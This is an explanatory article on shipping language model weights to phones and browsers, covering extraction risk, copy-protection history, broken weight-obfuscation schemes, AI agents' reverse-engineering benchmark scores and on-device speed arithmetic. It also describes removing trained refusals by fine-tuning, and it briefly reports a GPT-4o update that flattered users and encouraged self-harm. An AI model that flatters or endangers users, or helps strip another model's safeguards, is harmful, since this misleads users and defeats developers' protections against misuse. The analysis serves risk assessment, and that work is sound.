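# Shipping AI models on consumer devices: treating the weights as public and choosing what to ship

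## What it means to put a model's weights on a user's device

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own hardware, such as a phone or laptop, or in a browser on a desktop computer. The best-known chatbots instead run in a data centre, and the user's device sends them requests over the internet. Running a model locally means copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, onto the user's machine. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement. Many security engineers therefore advise developers to plan as if the weights of every shipped model were already public.

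Large companies now ship such models at scale. In June 2026 Apple introduced a family of models, two for its devices (with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters) and three for servers. In spring 2026 Google's Chrome browser started downloading a file of about 4 GB, called weights.bin, to users' computers. The file lets Gemini Nano, Google's small model for devices, run locally (Kerns 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). Gemini Nano also runs on phones, and the Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in April that it reached more than 140 million devices.

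### Weights and what people do with them

A model uses numbers called parameters to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Strictly, weights are only the largest group of parameters, but most writers use the two words interchangeably. A "3-billion-parameter model" is in practice a file of about 3 billion numbers, plus a description of how to combine them. Training sets these numbers, and inference is the use of the finished model. During inference, the processor combines the input with the weights, layer by layer, until it reaches a result. A language model repeats this process for each word or word fragment it writes. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so the same file can serve any number of requests.

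A model's size is the first obstacle to running it on a phone. At 16 bits per number, 3 billion weights fill 6 GB. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits reported that Apple's first on-device language model was compressed to 3.5 bits per weight, which brings 3 billion weights down to about 1.3 GB. Part of the reduction came from storing a short list of representative values and replacing each weight with a pointer into that list. This loses some precision. Apple described the accuracy as unchanged, but Trail of Bits doubted it.

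Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it takes far less data and computing power than training from scratch. A cheap form of it leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model for one task. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, gives an idea of the effort involved. An adapter for the on-device model takes about 160 MB, a basic task needs 100 to 1,000 examples, and a Mac with 32 GB of memory can do the training. (Distillation is a different process, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.)

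### Who holds the weights

When a model runs on a server, the developer keeps the only copy and users see only the responses to their requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the opposite case, an open-weight model, as one whose weights anyone can download.

An on-device model falls between the two. The file is on the user's disk, sometimes in plain sight. When a developer in Chrome's early preview group asked about storage, Steiner (2025), in *Checking storage use*, replied with the folder that contained Gemini Nano's weights.bin. Yet most users never touch the file and use the model only through a feature of the operating system or browser, much as they would use a server-side one. Users who find the file may still be unable to run it in other software, since the format may be undocumented or the contents encrypted. Extraction means obtaining usable weights from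 a device against the developer's wishes.

| | Server-side model | On-device model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | The developer | The developer and every device that runs the model | Anyone who downloads them |
| What an ordinary user can do | Send requests, usually under an account | Use the features that the system or browser offers | Run, alter and share the model |
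| What a skilled and determined user can do | Look for prompts that get past the safeguards | Try to extract the weights, and then do whatever an open-weight user can | The same as any other user, with more skill |
| What the developer can do after launch | Filter, log, suspend accounts, patch, withdraw | Update or delete the installed copy | Publish a better version, ask websites to remove the old one |

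### The argument for treating shipped weights as public

The argument has four premises:

1. The owner of a device controls its hardware.
2. The weights must be usable on the device, or the model cannot run there.
3. One successful extraction can supply everyone.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.

If all four hold, a developer should choose and test a model for devices as though publishing it.

Owners control the hardware of their devices, though to varying degrees. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), a paper on attacks against protected models, points out that a cloud service exposes only an interface for queries, while a device opens its software, memory and hardware connections to inspection. A locked phone restricts what its owner can do, and some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's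 operator. These measures make it harder to look inside, but the owner still has the device and can spend as long as they like examining it.

With present engineering, a model can run on a device only if its weights are there in usable form. A developer can encrypt the file in storage, but the weights have to be decrypted for the processor to do the arithmetic. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, but the full set is stored in the device's flash memory. Cryptographers can compute with weights that stay hidden throughout, but according to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), their methods take orders of magnitude more time and resources than normal inference, too much for real-time use of a large language model.

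Some ways of disguising weights take less computation, and Yang and colleagues tested one called TaylorMLP. It replaces some of a model's weights with coefficients from which a user can still compute the right outputs, up to eight times more slowly. This is meant to let a user run the model but not recover the original or use it efficiently at scale. Yang and colleagues' attack recovered the original weights. That does not prove that every such scheme will break, but a developer who uses one is relying on an informal claim that the weights are hard to recover.

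The premise about a single extraction mixes fact and prediction. The facts are that a copied file works as well as the original, and that devices running the same version of a model carry the same weights, even if each device encrypts them with its own key. An attacker can therefore pick the most weakly protected device on the market, while the developer has to protect all of them. Whether and when anyone will extract the weights is a matter of prediction. So is whether one extraction would make them generally available, because an attacker may prefer to keep them private, and a posted file may attract no attention. GitHub told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied widely available weights, that even publicly posted content is obscure by default and spreads only if people discover and share it.

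Once people have copies of a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, as two OpenAI models illustrate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a server-side model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have reversed a release of gpt-oss-120b this way, because it is an open-weight model. It had more than 3 million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. A website can stop offering the file, which makes the model harder to find, but people who already have it can keep using and sharing it.

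Takedown requests probably work least well on models small enough to fit on a phone. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can face legal pressure, but a small model can run without a data centre.

Developers of on-device models keep some control over the copies their own software manages. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser checks for a new version of Gemini Nano at start-up, downloads the whole model and swaps it in while the user works. Chrome also deletes the model when disk space runs low, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the user has not met the eligibility criteria for 30 days. This is a good way to get a fix to ordinary users, but it only affects the copy in Chrome's own folder and cannot recall one that somebody has moved to another disk.

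The argument for treating the weights as public depends most on a forecast that someone will extract them while the model is still worth having. Evidence supports this forecast, but it could be wrong, so the conclusion is best read as a rule for planning. A developer who wrongly counts on secrecy may face a harm that cannot be undone. Wrongly expecting extraction is also a mistake, because it can keep a useful model off devices for no good reason.

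The forecast's importance depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. If stronger models are free to download, a weaker one extracted from a device adds little risk. NTIA adopted this measure but warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

### What a holder of the weights gains

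When someone uses a model through an online interface, the developer can limit the number of requests, scan them for signs of misuse, block an answer before it is sent, and close the account. The developer has none of these controls over someone who holds the weights and runs the model on their own machine. Inference then uses that person's own electricity and computing time, and no one else sees the requests. Hospitals and banks value this privacy, as NTIA notes, but it also hides misuse.

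Some safeguards are easier to remove than others. Many filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone who holds the weights can choose not to run them, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. Trained refusals take more work to remove because they are part of the weights. Fine-tuning can still remove them, and people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering is a matter of how much effort the tampering takes. That effort starts low for a model small enough to run on a phone, because the Mac that trains a harmless adapter could also train a harmful one.

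Fine-tuning can also add abilities. A holder can train the model on specialist material its developer left out, or merge it with other models.

Models served online are also vulnerable. Users find prompts that defeat their refusals, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But these attempts pass through the developer's computers, where staff can notice a pattern and patch the weakness. A person with the weights can try prompts for as long as they like on a version that never changes, so a prompt that works once will keep working.

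### De facto release and deliberate release

A deployment that lets outsiders obtain weights the developer never published is a de facto release. In the long run, it may expose the developer in much the same way as a deliberate release, but other people don't get the same things from it.

Developers who release weights deliberately usually include a licence that sets out what users may do, even if its restrictions are hard to enforce. They often also publish a model card, which describes the model's intended uses, test results and safety features. Someone who extracts weights from a device gets no permission to use them and little explanation. The format is also less convenient. Developers of open-weight models often publish versions that are easy to fine-tune, whereas a device carries a compressed version prepared for particular chips, and an outsider may have to work out how to read it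 before doing anything else. This slows people down, but if the first person to solve the problem shares the method, others can reuse it.

A developer who publishes weights also chooses when to release them and can prepare, for instance with a staged release that gives vetted researchers access before the public. If someone extracts the weights from a device instead, the developer may learn of it months later or never, and so cannot say when copies without the device's safeguards began to circulate.

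Access is also unequal, which may be the worst feature of a de facto release. Publishing weights at least lets independent researchers look for problems, as they did with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. After an extraction, only people who were willing to break protections have the weights. Researchers who respect the developer's rights either don't extract the weights or don't share them. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found unencrypted parameters in 368 of 1,137 small, task-specific Apple model files (none of them Apple's large language models). They published their analysis without the weights, which they regard as Apple's property. Other researchers who want to check these models must repeat the extraction.

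Some arrangements fall between the two kinds of release. For the 2025 generation of its operating systems, Apple let members of its developer programme who accepted its terms download the on-device model's base assets, run the model and train adapters on their own machines. Apple released these assets deliberately, with a licence and instructions, but not openly. The last version of the toolkit for this work does not support the 2026 systems. Google has gone further with the newest Gemini Nano, which is based on Gemma 4, an open-weight model that outside developers could already try in April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that by late August Google listed seven phones that support the finished Gemini Nano 4. Researchers thus had months to study the base model before that list appeared, and a person who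 extracts the phone version mainly gains access to the changes Google made to that base.

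## How long secrecy lasts on hardware the user owns

Film studios and game publishers have shipped secrets to their customers' machines for about thirty years. A protected film has to play on hardware the buyer controls, just as an on-device model has to run there. The history of copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM), is therefore the longest record of how long such secrets last. It supports the forecast that someone will extract the protected material, but it is a poor guide to when that will happen.

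### Four protection systems

The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypted films on DVD, and every licensed player carried keys to decrypt them. Players went on sale in late 1996. CSS held for about three years, until a program called DeCSS that could decrypt the discs appeared in October 1999. Its designers had planned for a leaked player key. New discs could leave that key out, and the compromised player would no longer read them. But the keys were only 40 bits long, and once the algorithm was public, cryptanalysts could calculate the other player keys. Nobody could change the cipher in the discs and players people already owned.

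The industry designed the successor for Blu-ray and HD DVD, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), so that it could be repaired after a breach. It used strong standard encryption, and a licensing body could withdraw a compromised player's keys. The first discs came out in 2006. Before the end of that year a hobbyist had recovered the keys to individual films, and in February 2007 another posted a key that worked for every disc then on sale. The licensing body withdrew the affected keys that spring, but the replacement leaked in May, about a week before the first discs that depended on it went on sale. Later repairs protected new titles for a while, but not films on discs already in circulation.

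Google's Widevine protects streamed video at several levels of security. The lowest, L3, runs entirely in ordinary software. Streaming services accept it because it works on almost any device, but many send lower-resolution video to devices that rely on it. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3. It is unclear how long L3 had held by then, because people who break a system to copy films have little reason to say so. Google can end a particular break by updating the software, but the new version's secrets are still on the device, where its owner can look for them. Model developers can learn more from the streaming services, which choose what to send to a device according to how well it can protect the content.

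Denuvo, a layer of protective code for PC games, has the best record of the four. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that the first version, in 2014, lasted about a month. An upgrade then held for roughly a year and a half. By October 2017, crackers were breaking games on the day of release (Schneier 2017, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*). Another layer of code in 2018 extended the delay to weeks or months, but attackers caught up in 2019. From 2020 to 2025, most protected games remained uncracked. In December 2025, a group demonstrated a new kind of bypass that others soon applied to more games, and in 2026 *Resident Evil Requiem* was cracked after one hour.

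The bypass leaves Denuvo's code in place and requires players to switch off much of Windows' security, so it is less convenient than a crack that removes the protection. Cracks have also continued to appear. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo sued an unidentified person in September 2026 over cracks for at least 26 games, some released that year. The defendant replied online that everything would continue as normal, but ten days later Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026) reported that one bypass group was giving up.

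Denuvo may have resisted cracking for years as much because few people attacked it as because of its engineering. Tom's Hardware counts only two people who seem to have been trying to crack it between 2020 and 2025. A developer who hopes to keep a model's weights secret for as long is partly betting that few skilled people will try to extract them.

### The darknet argument

Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, offered a general explanation in 2002. All four worked at Microsoft. By "darknet" they meant the whole collection of channels through which people share copied files, from discs passed between friends to peer-to-peer programs. Their argument has three assumptions:

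1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed object in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those users.

If these hold, protection only has to fail once.

Biddle and colleagues also distinguished two ways a protection system can fail. In a "break-once, break everywhere" system, what an attacker learns from one player opens all the others. CSS was their model case, since the DeCSS code spread across websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. A stronger system confines the damage to the opened player, so the attacker has to start again on the next one. That helps a company that will release new films every week, but it does much less for a language model, because one opened phone yields the weights that all the others carry.

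Biddle and colleagues thought it easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect passive content such as music, because protecting passive content also requires the system to hide secrets. Weights are passive content in this sense. Even for the easier task, they observed that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed by then.

The argument is less absolute than its reputation, because Biddle and colleagues made the value of protection depend on how well the darknet works. Even sophisticated DRM achieves nothing if copies reach every interested person instantly, but weak DRM is highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups. They estimated that existing systems typically lasted months to years, though they added that most of what those systems had protected was of little interest or was available unprotected elsewhere. They also excluded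 military, industrial and personal secrets, which their owners don't distribute widely. The weights of a server-side model are that sort of secret, but a model on more than 140 million phones is a mass-market object, so the argument covers it.

### What the obfuscation theorem does and does not prove

Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and six co-authors asked whether a general method could do this securely. Their standard was that having the rewritten program should be no more useful than sending queries to the original on somebody else's server. Formally, an obfuscator O meets the standard if, for every efficient attacker A that receives O(P), there is an efficient simulator S that can only query the program P, and the probabilities that A and S output 1 differ by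 at most a negligible amount.

They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program by building programs that defeat it. The construction uses two long secret strings, α and β. Program C outputs β when its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Someone who has working copies of both, however thoroughly scrambled, can feed C into D and get 1. Someone who can only send queries will almost certainly never guess α, so to them C looks like a program that always outputs 0, and D would output 0 if given that program. Having the code therefore reveals something that queries do not. The full proof merges the two programs into one.

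This result rules out a universal tool that would make any program as opaque as a remote service. It doesn't show that a particular obfuscated language model can be broken, since nobody designed language models to have this self-defeating structure. It also doesn't show how long breaking one would take. Cryptographers have since found a weaker guarantee that is achievable in principle: if two programs are the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build this from well-studied assumptions, but such constructions are far too slow for a language model, and the guarantee doesn't directly ensure that weights stay hidden.

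Even if obfuscation hid the weights perfectly, the owner could still run the model in private, so hiding the weights would not prevent misuse that needs only the model's answers.

### What a delay is worth

Protecting a secret can be worth paying for even if the secret will eventually leak. The best numbers come from a study of Denuvo by William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, who analysed 86 protected games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

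A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers might target the most popular games first. Volckmann found no characteristic, including price and user ratings, that predicted an early crack, according to heise online's *Games*. The study therefore treats the timing of a crack as random and uses that randomness to estimate lost revenue. It uses Steam reviews and player counts in place of sales figures, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes.

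The loss depends heavily on when the game is cracked. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a crack in the first week loses the publisher about 20% of revenue, one after six weeks 5%, and one after twelve weeks almost nothing. Volckmann estimated these figures from proxies, and crack dates could still follow something the study did not measure, such as advance publicity. But the pattern makes sense, since most of a game's revenue arrives soon after release, so a publisher needs Denuvo to last only one season.

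A short calculation shows why the same protection can be good business and poor containment. Suppose that someone breaks the protection at a constant monthly rate r, and that the developer cares about the first G months. The chance that the protection is still intact after t months is e^(-rt). Adding up that chance from month 0 to month G gives the expected protected time:

(1 - e^(-rG)) / r

The chance of a break by the end of the period is 1 - e^(-rG). For a period of 12 months:

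| Monthly rate r | Expected protected time | Chance of a break within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.8 months | 95% |
| 0.10 | 7.0 months | 70% |
| 0.02 | 10.7 months | 21% |
| 0.0008 | 11.9 months | 1% |

At r = 0.25, a leak would occur within the year in 19 cases out of 20. Yet about 71% of games would get through their first six weeks uncracked, and about half would get through all twelve, by which time a crack costs the publisher almost nothing. A publisher could reasonably pay for that protection, but it would rarely keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for the full year.

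Even with better protection, at r = 0.02, the developer keeps on average almost 11 of the 12 months of protection, which is excellent for revenue, but still faces a one-in-five chance that the weights leak within the year. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a rate so low that a break would take about a century on average, and none of the four DRM systems came close to that. Rates also add up across devices. If a developer ships the same weights on ten kinds of device, each with an independent rate of 0.02, the combined rate is 0.2 and the chance of a leak within the year is 91%.

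Real breaks do not arrive at a constant rate. Denuvo's came in waves, because one discovery often helped attackers break many games. The formula still shows how differently the same r affects the two goals. Delay can protect revenue without containing a dangerous ability. Its value for safety depends on whether somebody uses the extra months, for instance to fix software flaws that a model could help attackers find.

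### Where the comparison with films and games breaks down

A small language model may be obsolete in a year, whereas a film can earn money for decades, and this ageing shortens G. If freely available models will match the shipped model in six months, then at r = 0.02 the chance of a leak that still matters is 11% instead of 21%. This helps with safety as well as revenue, provided that the free models catch up in the ability that causes concern. A developer who relies on this is predicting what other companies will release.

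Demand for model weights also differs from demand for films and games, which people copy to avoid paying for them. Chrome gives Gemini Nano to its users at no charge, and most of them have no reason to want the file, so the second assumption of Biddle and colleagues largely fails. With fewer people trying, breaks should be less frequent, and a leaked model may not spread far. But one copy of a dangerous model can be enough to cause harm if the wrong person has it, whereas one extra copy of a film makes little difference to a studio. Someone who wants weights for a harmful purpose also has good reason to keep quiet, so the public record may undercount breaks.

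The possible loss is also larger for a model than for a film. Piracy costs a film's publisher at most the revenue it expected, but someone with a model's weights can train the model to do things its developer excluded.

A game publisher can make its game contact a server from time to time, as Denuvo does, and refuse to run without a response. This is harder for model developers, many of whom put a model on the device so that it works offline.

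### The record for models

Many developers have not tried to keep their on-device models secret. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published attacks and defences, mostly for Android apps and the small task-specific models inside them. One survey it describes collected 16,500 apps in 2019 and recovered 211 models, of which 39.2% were obfuscated and 19.2% encrypted. A later survey of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models, depending on the store, had no protection. More than 80 apps shared one of the models, so extracting it from one app would have exposed it in all of them.

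The review also gives some reason to doubt how practical the attacks are. Of the 25 that Nayan and colleagues list, only ten had public code, and the team reproduced eight. An attack in a research paper may need much more work before it threatens a real product. Many of the defences also had no public code or did not work as described, and some used too much computation or battery power for ordinary phones.

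Gemini Nano is the clearest case of a large company's language model ending up somewhere the company did not intend. Google has offered it in Chrome since 2024, according to Android Authority. Around June of that year, a user named wave-on-discord posted a 1.78 GB copy of weights.bin in *gemini-nano* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Another user, oongaboongahacker, posted a file of the same name and size in *Gemini-Nano*, and it was still online nine months later. wave-on-discord later posted a 119 MB adapter in *gemini-nano-adapter*.

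The weights became public within months, but Chrome kept the file in an ordinary folder. The case therefore shows how soon a copy can appear when nothing prevents it, and is little evidence of how strong protection can be. The consequences seem to have been slight. One repost had only 102 likes after about five months and the other had 19 after nine, which fits GitHub's observation that posted material is obscure by default. Google has since published a related model itself.

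Researchers have proposed much stronger protection, but part of it has already failed. A phone's trusted execution environment is too small and slow to run a whole language model, so several designs keep only the lighter steps inside it. They disguise the weights, send the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip, and correct the result inside the trusted environment.

In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) explain why it is hard to disguise weights well. A completely random mask would hide them, but correcting for it would take as much computation as the multiplication that the scheme is meant to keep out of the protected area. Practical schemes therefore use simpler operations, such as shuffling and rescaling the columns of a weight matrix or adding a mask with a simple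 structure. The team showed that several published schemes are combinations of four such operations. All of them leave part of the original pattern visible to someone who knows the public model the developer started from.

The resulting attack produced substitute models about as accurate as the protected ones. It worked against ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published at leading conferences in 2025, so each was broken within two years of publication.

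The result has limits. The largest model in the main experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. The attack produces a working substitute, not an exact copy of the weights. It also assumes that the developer fine-tuned a publicly downloadable model, so a developer who trained a device model from scratch would not be exposed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also left out newer graphics chips that have their own hardware protection. They propose two additional operations that stopped their attack, but they tested these only against the unmodified attack and do not claim that the operations would stop every attack.

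### Whether AI agents shorten the work

Denuvo had years with few cracks because few people could do reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In 2026 AI agents became good at it.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, the most demanding test so far. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, so that no model could have seen them in training. They also wrote 44 protection mechanisms, including encrypted memory, tamper checks and online licensing, many similar to those in commercial products. The agents received 262 versions of the programs, some protected and some not, with six tasks for each.

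The protections worked well against most models. They cut the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.33 points out of 6 to 0.32, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 to 2.50. But OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, lost only 0.10 points, though each point cost about one and a half times as much as on unprotected programs. It spent an average of $13.50 and 18 minutes on each version that could be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with its safeguards off, the model solved 88.0% of the benchmark in one attempt and 99.2% within four, against 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

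Comparisons with people support the same conclusion. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), three of nine agents scored within one point of the best human reference on two small reverse-engineering tasks. The other six were much less consistent.

These tests don't measure the extraction of weights. SRE-Bench programs average about 17,000 lines of code, far fewer than the largest commercial programs, and their protections run in software on Linux, without the secure hardware of a modern phone. Safeguards also interfere, as refusals were the main reason that 81 of GPT-6 Astra's 262 public runs produced no gradable result. Spence and colleagues add that an agent with several candidate answers may fail to identify the right one. That obstacle is probably smaller for weights, since an agent can check whether a recovered model writes sensible text.

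Even so, estimates of r from before 2026 are probably too low for protection that relies on software alone. If agents only doubled a rate of 0.02, the chance of a leak within 12 months would rise from 21% to 38%, and if they quadrupled it, the chance would be 62%. Hardware protection may hold up better, but a developer who ships to many kinds of device has to account for those that lack it.

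## Estimating what local running gains in speed, cost and availability

A developer has to weigh the risk of extraction against the benefits of running a model locally. Besides privacy, these are speed, lower cost and offline use. The developer can get a fair estimate of speed and cost from simple arithmetic before building anything.

### Why memory limits speed

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. Each weight is used for many words at a time, so the processor's arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. In the second, decoding, the model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Each token requires another pass through the weights. *LazyWeights* (2026), a study of compressed models on small devices, notes that this pass involves only two arithmetic operations per weight. The processor could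 do far more arithmetic in the time a weight takes to arrive from memory, so it spends most of this phase waiting for weights.

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured memory bandwidth of 57 to 60 GB/s on a 2024 phone, the Xiaomi 15, in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*. Bandwidth limits speed because the phone must read all of a dense model's weights from memory for every token it generates. A dense model with 3 billion weights at 2 bits each, the precision Apple reported in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), takes up 0.75 GB, so at 60 GB/s the phone can generate at most 80 tokens a second. A dense model with 20 billion weights at the same precision would take up 5 GB, which lowers the limit to 12 tokens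 a second.

Real speeds fall below the ceiling. On the Xiaomi 15, a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has a ceiling of 40 tokens a second, and Cai and colleagues measured 27 with the open-source program llama.cpp. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ceiling was 17 and the measured speed was 13. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that data-centre chips serving one user reached between 19% and 81% of their ceilings. The chips with the fastest memory reached the smallest share, so a phone with twice the bandwidth may not generate text twice as fast. Long conversations also lower the ceiling, because the model has to read its stored record of earlier tokens as well as the weights.

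Google's *Gemma 4* reports speeds for the two open-weight models behind the newest Gemini Nano. On the graphics chips of two 2025–26 flagship phones, the smaller model, E2B, generates 52 to 56 tokens a second and the larger, E4B, generates 22 to 25. E2B's file is 2.58 GB, so reading all of it for each token at 60 GB/s would limit the model to about 23 tokens a second. But much of the file is lookup tables, from which the model reads only a few rows per token. An estimate therefore has to count the bytes read per token, which can be far fewer than the bytes on disk.

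In an outside test, the preview version of Gemini Nano 4 fell short of the speed Google had advertised, which was up to four times that of earlier versions. In Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), the Fast version averaged about 19 tokens a second on a Pixel 10 Pro XL, twice the 9.6 of its predecessor, and the Full version averaged 5.3. These figures include the time spent reading the prompt, and the tester estimated token counts from the length of the text. Fast's answers were also longer, often by half, so it frequently finished no sooner than the old model. People read roughly 5 to 10 tokens a second, by the article's estimate, so extra speed matters most for text that nobody reads as it appears, such as a rewritten email.

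One technique gets around the limit of one token per pass. A small add-on guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass through its weights. It keeps only the guesses that match what it would have written, so the output doesn't change. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) reports nearly two extra tokens per pass on Pixel 9 and 10 phones. That would almost triple the speed ceiling if guessing and checking took no extra time. In practice, Google reports a speedup of up to 2.2 times for Gemma 4 on phone graphics chips.

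### How Apple fits 20 billion parameters on a phone

Memory capacity separately limits model size. The iPhone 17 has 8 GB of working memory and the Pro has 12 GB, according to Dubach, but the operating system and other apps need much of it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the practical maximum for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters in 4-bit form.

Flash storage, where a phone keeps photos and apps, has far more room but is much slower. *Lever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical speed as 5 GB/s, a twelfth of the bandwidth assumed above. In the paper's test, a 14-billion-parameter model running from flash on a OnePlus 12 phone took 2.1 seconds per token, 93% of it spent fetching weights.

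A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The choice changes from token to token, so the phone has to keep fetching blocks into memory. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran a 35-billion-parameter model of this kind, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Each token needs 320 expert blocks, or 566 MB of data if none is already in memory. Even with a cache for recently used blocks, the phone generated only about 2 to 3 tokens a second. Better software might improve on that, since Shams's program also reads the prompt one token at a time.

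Apple's answer is AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of its two 2026 device models. Apple describes a design that chooses experts for a whole prompt:

1. The full model stays in flash storage. A set of shared experts, which every request uses, stays in working memory.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small dense part of the model reads it and selects the other experts it needs.
3. The phone copies those experts into memory and joins them to the shared ones. The result is an ordinary dense model with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
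4. That model writes the answer. From time to time during a long answer, the system selects again and swaps experts where necessary.

Apple fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each kind of task. Dictation and speech, for instance, use 1 billion.

Copying weights from flash once per answer, rather than once per token, allows much faster generation. Suppose that the model uses 2 bits per weight, as Apple's 2025 model did, and that a request needs 4 billion parameters, or 1 GB. Copying them all from flash takes 0.2 seconds. If the phone did this for every token, it could write at most 5 tokens a second. If it does this once for a 200-token answer, copying adds 1 millisecond per token to the 17 milliseconds already spent reading the weights from memory, and the limit rises to about 57 tokens a second. Reselecting experts adds some time, but the shared experts stay in memory,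 so the phone copies less than 1 GB at the start.

The method comes from *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple and elsewhere. A 302-million-parameter predictor is trained to read a prompt and score the rows and columns of a larger model's weight matrices, so that only the most useful are kept. A 9-billion-parameter model cut to 3 billion this way averaged 42.0 on three coding tests, compared with 34.3 for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and 44.2 for the full 9-billion one. The gain was smaller on open-ended instructions. On one such test, the cut-down model scored 18.6, the ordinary one 15.8 and the full one 24.8. Choosing and loading the weights took about 0.1 seconds, but this was on graphics processors of a kind that phones don't have, so the figure doesn't show how long loading from flash would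 take.

Apple's launch results for AFM 3 Core Advanced cover voice and dictation. Human graders preferred its dictation in 44.7% of comparisons with the old system and preferred the old system's in 17.6%. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, the model runs on Macs, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, and the iPhone Air.

This design also lets an attacker extract a larger model. Limited working memory used to restrict a phone's model to a few billion parameters, but the phone now stores 20 billion. An attacker who moved the weights to a desktop computer with enough memory could load every expert and avoid the slow copying. Running all the experts together might not improve the model much, because Apple trained it to use a few at a time. But the attacker would have its full range of knowledge, including experts for subjects that the phone's features rarely use.

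### When a server answers sooner

Running a model locally removes network delay, which people often give as the reason to do it. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* puts a round trip to a server at hundreds of milliseconds. But the user notices the time to first token, which also includes prefill, the processing of the prompt, and a phone does this more slowly than a data centre.

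Google's phone figures can be roughly compared with those in Design for Online's *Google*, a listing for hosted models. Google's times to first token correspond to a prompt of about 1,000 tokens at its stated prefill speeds. The table adds the time to write a 200-token answer.

| Model and where it runs | Time to first token | Tokens per second | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics chip | 0.3 s | 52 | 4.1 s |
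| Gemma 4 E2B, same phone, main processor | 1.8 s | 47 | 6.1 s |
| Gemma 4 E4B, same phone, graphics chip | 0.8 s | 22 | 9.9 s |
| Gemma 3n 4B, server | 0.4 s | 46 | 4.7 s |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, server | 0.3 s | 50 | 4.3 s |

The server times are the best in the listing, and a poor mobile connection would add to them, but the network matters little for an answer of this length. The last row is the least favorable to local running, because a server can answer with a 25-billion-parameter model in about the time the phone's smallest model takes.

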